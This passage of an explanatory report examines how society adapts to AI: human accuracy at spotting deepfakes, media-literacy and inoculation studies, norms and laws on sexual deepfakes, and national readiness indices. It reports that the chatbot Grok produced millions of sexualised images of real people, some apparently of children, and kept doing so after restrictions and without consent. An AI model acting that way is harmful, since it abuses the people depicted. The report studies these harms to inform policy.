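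The gap between take-home and supervised marks is a useful indicator of how unreliable unsupervised marks have become. It doesn't measure learning well, because the two exams asked different questions. The class was also unusually large, with 86 students instead of the usual 30 or fewer, and the take-home format had probably attracted many of them. A better measure of learning would be to repeat some unpublished questions in a supervised exam every year and check whether each new group of students answers them as well as earlier groups did.

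## Whether people can tell true from false

Universities can keep AI writing from distorting marks by supervising exams, even if nobody can recognise it. But people who get a call in a familiar voice, or see a shocking video in their feed, usually have to judge for themselves whether it is real. If the public has become better at this, fakes should do less harm even though they are as easy to make as before. People's own ratings of their ability are the cheapest measure, but they are unreliable.

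### Confidence and awareness

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults watched 18 short silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Before starting, each person estimated how many they would correctly identify as real or generated. The average estimate was 61.9% and the average score was 62.5%, so the public as a whole seems to judge its own ability very accurately.

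The match between expected and actual scores disappears when participants are grouped by score. The weakest quarter scored 45%, slightly worse than a coin toss, but had expected 59%. The strongest quarter scored 82% and had expected 64%. Luck explains a good part of the gap in scores, because the test had only 18 videos. But confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy in averages over large groups, where luck mostly cancels out. Older participants scored lower than younger ones but didn't rate themselves correspondingly lower. People who rated their own AI literacy highly scored better, but they also overestimated themselves more.

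Heavier users of AI tools were more overconfident, so a survey that finds rising confidence may only reflect wider use of AI. Overconfidence could also be harmful. Participants who were too sure of their judgments were more willing to share videos they believed were real, though Xue and colleagues can't show that one caused the other.

Awareness of deepfakes is no better as an indicator. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that the share of Americans surveyed who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in February 2021 to 8% in November 2022, though the second survey used a different recruitment platform, which may explain some of the fall. Having heard of deepfakes gives people a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't help them work out which videos to suspect.

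### Discernment and response bias

Skill and suspicion are easy to confuse because both increase the number of fakes that people catch. Psychologists separate them with signal detection theory. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reported every faint blip would miss few planes but would also report a lot of static.

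The theory assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but both kinds of item vary, so their impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Researchers calculate both from the share of fakes that people flag (hits) and the share of real items that they flag by mistake (false alarms):

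**d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)**

**c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] ÷ 2**

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(70%) is 0.52. A d′ of zero means people did no better than guessing. A positive c means they tended to answer "real", and a negative c means they tended to answer "fake".

Here is an invented public before and after a campaign that warns everyone about deepfakes:

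| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 50% | 70% |
| Real items flagged | 20% | 38% |
| **Discernment (d′)** | **0.84** | **0.83** |
| **Response bias (c)** | **0.42** | **−0.11** |

People have not become better at telling real items from fake ones. The organisers could truthfully announce that people now catch 40% more fakes, but this is only because people doubt everything more. In a feed of 10,000 items, 100 of them fake, they would catch 20 more fakes and wrongly doubt about 1,800 more real items.

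Tests need to include real items as well as fakes, but the scoring also matters. Subtracting false alarms from hits gives 30 percentage points before the campaign and 32 after it, which looks like a small gain. Higham, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, warns that researchers using a similar shortcut, the difference between people's average ratings of true and false items, have reported better discernment when only the bias had changed. He recommends the AUC, which developers also use for deepfake detectors, because it doesn't depend on where people set their threshold.

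### How well people recognise fakes

The broadest summary of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), *As good as chance*, which pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants:

| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |
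| **All** | **56%** | **49–62%** | **67** |

Every interval includes 50%, so the pooled results don't rule out guessing. Accuracy was 65% in experiments that gave people help, such as training with feedback or advice from an AI detector. A later meta-analysis of still faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), found almost the same overall average, 56.1%. Because it pooled 36 studies of one kind of fake, it could show that this was better than chance.

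These averages combine kinds of fake that people detect at very different rates. Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested people on clips from Veo 3 and two other recent generators. Participants recognised 79% of the clips in which software had animated a still picture, but only 43% of those made from a written description. They also mistook 36% of the real footage for AI. These rates give a d′ of about 1.2 for animated pictures and 0.2, close to guessing, for clips made from text.

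Portraits are an exception to the poor results. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people correctly judged about 85% of real photos and the same share of AI portraits, a d′ of about 2.1. They found pictures from Google's Imagen 3 easier to judge than those from ChatGPT. Scores like these should be reported with their dates. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used images from July 2025 and tested people around the end of that year. It presents its results as a record of what people could detect then, since generators improve and people learn new cues.

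The best comparison over time concerns voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 study in which visitors to a website listened to clips and judged each one real or fake. The new version had 1,768 players and fakes from 138 speech systems, compared with 472 players and 13 systems in 2021. The last two rows below follow from their figures:

| | 2021 | 2026 |
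|---|---|---|
| Fakes recognised | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips recognised | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| **Discernment (d′)** | **1.21** | **0.92** |
| **Response bias (c)** | **0.00** | **−0.10** |

Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The signal detection figures suggest that listeners became more distrustful but, to a larger degree, also became less able to tell real from fake. If fakes sound more like real speech, listeners can keep catching the same share of them only by doubting more real clips. The trend is uncertain because the players chose to take part and the two tests can't have used the same recordings, since some of the real clips in 2026 came from a collection published in 2022.

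Voices like those a fraudster would use are even harder to recognise as fake. Players recognised only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, listeners did worse than chance. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, the typical listener who heard a real recording followed by a clone of the same voice took them for the same person 83% of the time.

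### Tips and training

Experiments on media literacy mostly test short interventions, the best-known being Facebook's tips for spotting false news. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2020 study found the tips improved Americans' discernment by 26.5% but had no effect in a population that used little social media.

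Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report less encouraging results in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They randomly assigned 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong to a control group or to see media-literacy tips, a fact-check or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, nearly all the interventions lowered belief in both the false and the true claims. The researchers also tested new versions designed to avoid this, such as tips on spotting biased news instead of fake news, but these did no better. In Hong Kong, the effects were too small to be statistically significant. A week later, the American participants showed neither effect.

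Training on synthetic images has a similar problem. Kamali and colleagues describe an experiment in which lessons about AI-made faces raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. This probably still improves discernment, but in a feed where nearly every face is real, it would cause more mistakes than it prevents.

It seems possible to teach people to spot fake images without making them doubt real ones. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave 1,200 Americans one of five short lessons or none. The lessons included written tips, a game and an explanation of how image generators work. They improved recognition of fake images by up to 13 points, and people trusted real images as much as before.

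Kamali and colleagues tested a 30-minute online presentation in which an expert taught 32 US government intelligence analysts the typical flaws of AI images, such as malformed hands, garbled text and impossible shadows, and warned them not to rely on any single clue. The analysts judged 40 images before the session and 40 after it, half of them real. Accuracy rose from 72% to 81% and d′ rose by 0.36, with no significant change in response bias. Most of the gain came from real images, which the analysts had too often called fake before the training. The study was small and had no control group, so practice on the first 40 images may explain some of the gain. The training will also become outdated as generators stop making those mistakes.

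None of this shows what a school could achieve by teaching the subject for a year. A course has time to repeat lessons and build habits, such as looking up who published a claim, that a half-hour session on image flaws can't instil.

### The dispute over inoculation

Another approach is to warn people about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language or conspiratorial reasoning, before they encounter them. Supporters call this "inoculation" or "prebunking", by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened virus. Two of the best-known versions are the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In the usual experiment, people rate true and false news items, play the game (or Tetris, in a control group) and rate items again.

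Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used signal detection methods to reanalyse five earlier studies of the two games. Where the true and false items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players rated all news as more false, much like the public after the invented scare campaign. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that this can be worse than gullibility, since someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may be harmed more than someone who believes a silly rumour.

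Researchers who had developed inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, an earlier review of 42 studies by Lu, Hu and colleagues, similarly found that inoculated people believed false items less and real ones slightly more.

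Stafford finds the reply fairly persuasive but notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, having more of them doesn't correct it. For example, the false items might contain unusually obvious signs of manipulation, so players would learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news.

However, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* found that media-literacy training and inoculation initially made people more reluctant to believe claims, but no better at telling true from false. It combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. This ability did improve after three to four weeks, though people were also more reluctant to believe claims by then. Paying people for correct answers was the only thing that helped them tell true from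 false without making them more doubtful. This suggests that some of what looks like a lack of skill is a lack of effort.

The two sides use similar methods and sample sizes, so they most likely disagree because they include different experiments and news items. A test by an independent group, using recent news items that neither side picked, would be more useful than pooling the old data again. Inoculation probably helps people judge material that resembles the training. It may help little against deepfakes, since a calm request for a bank transfer in a faked voice may involve none of the techniques that the games teach.

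The effects of training fade. "Booster" sessions that refresh people's memory of the lesson make the effects last longer, and they work about equally well for text, videos and games, according to Neuroscience News. The number of people who have ever taken a course is a weak leading indicator, because many of them will have forgotten what they learned.

### The liar's dividend

Excessive doubt may also increase the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from claiming that real evidence is fake. Such claims may sound more plausible as deepfakes become better known.

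Schiff and colleagues measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians had said something offensive. The researchers then showed some of them an invented response in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed the politician's opponents. The table compares each with silence, in standard deviations of support for the politician:

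| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can know what is true" | +0.17 | No significant effect in either experiment |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | No significant effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

The effects in text are large enough to matter. In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal with no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim. The claims had some effect even on supporters of the other party.

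Falsely calling a scandal fake did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. It reduced belief in the scandal in only one experiment, from 44% to about 35%. That experiment asked more precisely than the others whether the politician had really said the words. Calling the scandal fake earned politicians more support than apologizing, but its advantage over a plain denial was not statistically significant. Much of the liar's dividend may have nothing to do with AI, since politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes.

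The results for video are reassuring but old. The last experiment took place in November 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. It was also the only one to find a liar's dividend for video, and Schiff and colleagues suggest that either growing familiarity with deepfakes or the partisan mood just after an election could explain this. Repeating the video experiment every year would show whether the dividend grows as fakes improve, which would mean that the public's suspicion has begun to protect liars.

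### What would count as adaptation

Improved literacy would count as adaptation if people got better at telling true from false in tests, without the improvement coming from more doubt overall, and if more people checked important requests.

A good test of discernment would measure each year how well a random sample of the public can tell real items from fakes. It should include a fixed set of fakes, reused every year, and a new set from current generators. A rise in d′ (a measure of how well people distinguish real from fake) on the fixed set would show that people have learned something, provided the items haven't leaked. If d′ rises on the fixed set but falls on the current one, people are learning but the generators are improving faster.

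The results should always include c. Some increase in suspicion is reasonable if fakes have become more common, but a falling c with a flat d′ means the public has only become more doubtful. The scores will also somewhat overstate people's ability, because participants know they are looking for fakes, while people scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for them.

Even a large improvement in people's ability to tell real voices from cloned ones would not be enough to protect against phone fraud. A listener with the d′ of 0.92 from the 2026 voice study would have to reject about 69% of genuine calls to let through only 8% of fake ones by ear. If a cloned voice fooled 80% of a firm's clerks, but 90% of all the clerks called back on a known number before sending money, whether or not they believed the voice, the fraud would also succeed in 8% of attempts, and genuine callers would lose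 a few minutes.

Calling back has to be automatic to work, because clerks who call back only when something sounds wrong are still relying on their ability to tell true from false. Surveys would probably overstate how many people check, much as they overstate weak performers' skill, so firms should make unannounced test calls and count how many staff call back before they pay.

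## Social norms and law on sexual deepfakes

A fake nude picture passed round by classmates can humiliate a girl even if everyone knows it is fake. She has no defence like that of a clerk, who can detect a cloned voice by calling the person back. Her protection depends on whether other people refuse to make, share or look at such images, and on whether the law requires someone to stop them.

### How to measure a norm

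According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016), people follow a rule as a social norm when three conditions hold. They believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation). They believe that enough others think they should follow it, or will punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). And they prefer to follow it because of those beliefs, so they would act differently if the beliefs changed (a conditional preference). A boy who would never make a fake nude, whatever his friends thought, is following his conscience rather than a social norm.

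At a school, researchers could measure the three parts like this:

| Part of the norm | Survey question | Behaviour to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical expectation | Of ten students in your year, how many would refuse to pass on a fake nude of a classmate? | How many students pass such images on |
| Normative expectation | Of ten students in your year, how many said that passing it on is wrong? | Whether students object, report it or shun the sender |
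| Conditional preference | What would a student do if his friends all disapproved? And if none of them did? | Whether sharing falls once students learn what their classmates think |

The second question has a correct answer, so researchers can pay people for accurate guesses. Bicchieri and Erte Xiao introduced this method in 2009. They first asked people what they thought was right, then paid them to predict everyone's answers. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough point out in *Measuring norms* that nobody pays for honesty in the first step, so people may give the respectable answer, which is an obvious risk with sexual deepfakes. For the third part, researchers use vignettes, short stories in which they vary what other people do or think. Bicchieri, Vallier and colleagues combined vignettes with a survey in *Exploring Poverty's Roots within US Communities* (2024), on a different subject.

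Most surveys ask only for people's own opinions, which can be misleading. Suppose 27 students in a class of 30 think it is wrong to share fake nudes, but each guesses that only ten others agree. An opinion survey would show that 90% disapprove, yet a boy who receives a picture may forward it because he expects his friends to laugh.

Legal text does not measure any of the three parts of a norm. A statute records what a legislature prohibited, but people may not have heard of it, or may obey it only because they fear the police. Norms also differ between groups. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) studies the online communities that sustain the making of sexual deepfakes, and a member may expect praise there for something his colleagues would condemn.

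### From a Reddit forum to the classroom

In December 2017 the technology site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. Reddit banned the resulting forum in February 2018, but the software was already spreading. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude let people without technical skill make a fake nude from a photo of a clothed woman. Its developer withdrew it within days, but others copied it. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites news reports that apps on the messaging service Telegram had produced fake nudes of more than 680,000 women.

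Image generators that anyone can download and adapt made it easier to create deepfakes of particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models built for this purpose, which had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models that the researchers analysed in detail, 96% targeted women, including Instagram users with few followers.

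"Nudify" apps had reached schools by 2023. That September, more than twenty girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had made fake nudes of them. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, *In Deep Trouble*, 15% of American high school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school in the past school year. The child protection charity Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

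Estimates of how many adults have been victims of sexual deepfakes vary widely. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery*, surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries, and 2.2% said they had been victims. A 2022 survey by Flynn and colleagues, cited in *Behind the Deepfake*, put the figure at 14.1%, but it also covered images altered by other means and threats to share them, so the two figures can't show a trend. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that there is still little research on how often people create such images.

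Counts of people targeted by sexual deepfakes can vary widely with the definition used. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that about one in six of the women are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, but they found manipulated images online for only eight members, all women. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudify app beside a person's portrait or biography. Many of the remaining results were search records of content that may have been removed or may never have existed. The figure of eight is probably an undercount, since the team searched only by name, while the one-in-six figure overstates how many of the women have had such images made of them.

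### What people condemn

People condemn making and sharing sexual deepfakes more strongly than looking at them. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of My Body*, asked 315 Americans about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed making sexual deepfakes without consent and opposed sharing them even more, but some found seeking them out more acceptable. Among the young people in Thorn's survey, 84% thought deepfake nudes harm the person shown.

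People who use sexual deepfakes seem not to share the norm against them. *Behind the Deepfake* cites a report by the website Home Security Heroes in which three quarters of deepfake pornography users felt no guilt. I would not rely on the exact figure, which comes from a commercial website, but a norm that viewers don't share does not reduce their demand.

None of these surveys included questions about what people expect of others, so they measure opinions rather than norms. They also used different questions and samples, and nobody seems to have repeated the same survey over several years, so we can't tell whether condemnation has grown. The technology writer Masnick thinks people should shun users of nudify apps and that "the shunning here is still catching up to the technology", which is plausible but is one observer's impression.

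### Nine years of legislation

Legislators started with the people who share the images, and only later placed duties on platforms and toolmakers:

| In force | Measure | Time since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Virginia extends its law on sharing intimate images to faked ones | 1 year 7 months |
| January 2024 | England and Wales criminalise sharing them | 6 years 1 month |
| March 2025 | UK platforms must limit illegal content and remove it swiftly | 7 years 3 months |
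| May 2025 | The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publishing them a US federal crime | 7 years 5 months |
| February 2026 | England and Wales criminalise making or requesting them | 8 years 2 months |
| May 2026 | US platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | 8 years 5 months |
| December 2026 | The EU bans AI systems that make them | 9 years |

Most other American states followed Virginia. The UK now also has a 48-hour limit, while the EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues. In September 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images (Ofcom, 2026).

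The legal lag ranges from nineteen months to nine years, depending on which law is taken to end it. A fair comparison between countries has to use the same type of legal duty for each. If the lag ends when a regulator can penalise a platform for leaving the images up, it was a little over seven years in the UK and almost eight and a half in the United States. Ogburn had to guess when the need for accident laws arose, whereas a researcher can date the start of this lag from a published report. That start is still debatable, because a lag for nudify apps would begin with DeepNude in 2019.

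A legal duty can also exist for some time before it has any effect. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming consent. When the reporters uploaded an AI-generated photo of a person to ten sites, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

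One day is too short to judge the EU's ban on AI nudification, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification tools, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Ten nudification sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Researchers could use that figure as a baseline, but they would also have to look for new sites that replace the old ones.

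### Grok in January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the results publicly. This tested existing norms and laws on a far larger scale than any earlier case.

The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images over eleven days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images, found that 12,995 were sexualised, and applied that proportion to the total of 4.6 million images.

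The two estimates are closer than they look. CCDH included men and children and covered two more days, and its figure for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Neither estimate counts only illegal images, since "sexualised" can include an adult in a bikini.

CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the evidence. The estimate is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, and some sexualised images of children may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

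X and the regulators responded as follows:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X |
| 9 January | X introduces its first limits on the feature |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X restricts the feature further |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator opens an investigation |

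Regulators began asking questions quickly but were slow to reach decisions. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the regulator had dropped the child-access part of the case for now and was still gathering evidence on illegal content. Vergnolle, writing in December, treats the Commission's case as undecided too.

The laws also had gaps. In February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because British law covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. The standalone app reportedly continued to undress people in photos after X introduced restrictions on 14 January (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). In the EU, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports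 mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

The American duty to remove images within 48 hours did not yet apply, and it would have been poorly suited to the volume of images. The duty begins only when a victim finds an image and asks for its removal, and at the rate CCDH estimated, Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day.

The evidence on norms is mixed. Many users made their requests in public, which suggests they didn't expect much punishment from the people around them, but there was also a global outcry. To judge how widely the norm had failed, one would need to know how many different people made requests, since a small minority can generate millions of images.

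X's restrictions, like the EU's ban on nudify tools, were a capability-modifying intervention rather than adaptation, even if public anger and regulators' questions hastened them. They were also incomplete. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

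### From laws passed to repeat victimisation

The number of laws passed is the weakest indicator of adaptation to sexual deepfakes. Umbach and colleagues found victims and perpetrators in countries that already had relevant laws. Courts may also strike a law down. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 Grok's developer, xAI, sued to block the ban. Masnick disapproves of the apps but considers the ban badly drafted and clearly unconstitutional.

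The number of cases brought is a somewhat better indicator, because cases show that somebody is enforcing the law. But it depends on how many offenses are detected as well as how many are committed, as does the number of students caught cheating. A successful case also may not end the harm. Authorities seized a deepfake site called CFAKE in June 2026, yet almost four months later Shultz and colleagues still found Google results from it for the names of ten members of the European Parliament.

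Removal times come closer to what victims experience if they are measured from when the image was posted. Suppose a victim discovers an image 30 days after it was posted and requests its removal that day, and the platform removes it two days later. The platform has met a 48-hour limit, but the image was online for 32 days. Regulators should therefore record the full time online and check whether copies remain elsewhere. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the American removal duty, invites victims to report platforms that miss the deadline. Those complaints can identify bad platforms, but they leave out victims who never found the image or gave up.

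A stronger indicator is the share of victims who obtain effective help, such as the removal of all known copies or support from their school. Helpline records cover only the victims who call, so researchers would have to find victims through a population survey and ask whether they sought help and what happened.

Repeat victimisation is the strongest of these indicators because it shows whether the response stopped the harm. Researchers could follow victims for a year and record how many had the same images reappear or new ones made. They would also need the yearly rate of first-time victims, since a country could protect known victims well while abusers moved on to other people. They should also ask whether victims have withdrawn from public life, because repeat victimisation may fall if the abuse drives victims to leave and delete their photos. Shultz and colleagues cite research by the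 organisation HateAid in which 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence considered leaving politics.

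## Combining indicators into a readiness score

A low rate of repeat victimisation can show that a country protects people from sexual deepfakes, but it does not indicate how well the country would handle an AI-assisted cyberattack. Governments and AI developers that want to judge a country's overall readiness may prefer a composite index, which combines many indicators into one score. Such scores are common in public health, and researchers have begun to design them for AI.

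### Building an index

Suppose researchers want to compare how ready two countries are for AI-assisted hacking. They first define what they mean by readiness, then choose proxies they can measure, such as the share of firms that require a second proof of identity at login. The proxies come in different units, so the researchers convert each one to a scale from 0 to 100:

**score = 100 × (value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)**

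Finally, they multiply each score by a weight and add the results. Here is an invented example with two proxies:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that require a second proof of identity | 80% | 50% |
| Score (0% to 100%) | 80 | 50 |
| Security specialists per 100,000 people | 100 | 300 |
| Score (0 to 400 specialists) | 25 | 75 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **52.5** | **62.5** |
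| **Total with 80% of the weight on login checks** | **69** | **55** |

Country B leads with equal weights, but Country A leads once login checks make up more than 62.5% of the total weight. Country A would also lead with equal weights, by 45 to 40, if the researchers had set the top of the specialist scale at 1,000 instead of 400.

Adding scores also lets a strength offset a weakness. A country with many specialists but no login checks could get the same total as one that is mediocre at both, even though thieves may need only one weakness to get in.

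Researchers can ask experts to set each indicator's weight, or use a statistical method such as principal components analysis, which finds the combination of indicators that captures most of the variation between countries. The methodology of the GHS Index (2021), which ranks 195 countries by readiness for epidemics, covers both. But experts can disagree, and the indicators that vary most between countries don't necessarily measure what protects people.

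### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, by Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, adapts this approach to AI. It sorts indicators into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk. Coping capacity covers the resources that help it absorb a shock and recover in the immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity covers policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term. These are some of the suggested indicators:

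| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerability** | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital capacity; population health and density; presence of terrorist groups; availability of weapons materials |
| **Coping capacity** | Incident response teams; number of security professionals; patch adoption rates | Emergency plans; stocks of medicines; training for first responders |
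| **Adaptive capacity** | Training of future specialists; security standards; AI literacy; AI tools for defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; monitoring; preparedness of citizens |

National income, the quality of the state, democracy and peace count towards vulnerability for both risks.

The groups overlap, so a total score gives extra weight to anything that counts in two of them. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, is a vulnerability, but it also reduces a country's ability to cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm a society would suffer if it did not respond at all, which would have separated vulnerability from the ability to cope, but they decided this would be too hard to measure.

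They suggest that developers could use the results to set safeguards by country. If a country is badly prepared for cyberattacks, a developer might choose different tests before releasing a model there, or make the model refuse more requests. If the country is well prepared, a model with some hacking ability might need less attention. Governments could use the same results to decide where to invest.

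Setting safeguards by country makes sense for harm that stays near the user, but hacking crosses borders. A looser filter in a well-defended country would also help someone there attack a hospital in a badly defended one. For cyberattacks, developers would have to consider the readiness of the likely victims' countries, which could be anywhere.

### Australia and the missing baseline

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, partly because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They used government reports, academic studies and international rankings, but often struggled to find recent figures. The GHS Index publishes its component scores for biological risks, but they found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail, so they used the number of software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for security professionals. One entry, a grade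 of B− for how well Australia meets a NATO standard, apparently came from the chatbot Claude.

The data pointed to gaps in medical stockpiles and supply chains, in chemical and biological training, in the screening of orders for dangerous materials, and in government cybersecurity and its workforce. But different figures on the same subject gave very different impressions:

| Subject | Encouraging figure | Worrying figure |
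|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 5th in the world for health system capacity | 2.5 beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD |
| Oversight of risky biological research | 2nd in the world | A score of only 50%, and no duty to screen DNA orders before sale |
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a global index | Only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |

Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total score, because they meant the trial mainly to reveal practical problems. The biggest problem was that they had no baseline. They had not defined how much readiness is enough or collected the same data for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's results were adequate.

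Scoring more countries would show which are ahead, but the leaders may still be unprepared. Australia, for example, came second with half marks. Some indicators have a built-in target. The GHS Index gives full marks for one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people, which Australia has. Such a target is a useful baseline only if countries that reach it suffer less harm, and researchers can check that only after something has gone wrong.

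### Assessing a company instead of a country

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to examine how a company makes society more or less resilient. They focused on AI agents, which plan and use tools to carry out tasks. They sorted the high-priority recommendations in a risk-management guide from the University of California, Berkeley, into the framework's three groups and condensed them into 14 indicators. They added two of their own, one on how widely and in what critical settings a company deploys its agents, and one on the AI tools it provides for defence.

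Half of the 16 indicators fall under adaptive capacity, mostly because the guide had more recommendations of that kind. Simply adding up the indicators would make adaptive capacity count for half of the total, even though no one decided that it should.

As a trial, Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and sorted 142 relevant passages by indicator. They did not give Microsoft a score. The documents were strongest on resilience measures that also help sell products, such as verifiable identities for agents, tests of what agents can do and security software. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as firm limits on what it will release, public incident reporting and compensation for people its agents harm. Microsoft also promotes agents as "digital workers" that need less and less human approval, which the researchers treat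 as adding to society's vulnerability.

Simons and colleagues warn that Microsoft may have practices that its public documents don't mention, and that they can't verify whether it carries out the ones it describes. They consider the undisclosed practices less likely to be in place, which seems reasonable when assessing one company. But companies that knew they would be compared this way could improve their results just by publishing more.

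The sorting also depends on judgment. The researchers write that the documents do not discuss rapid intervention, yet under that indicator they list a Microsoft product that detects and stops agents' risky actions. They propose checking whether independent coders would agree, and whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Nobody has yet done the second check for AI, but public health has a good test case.

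### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

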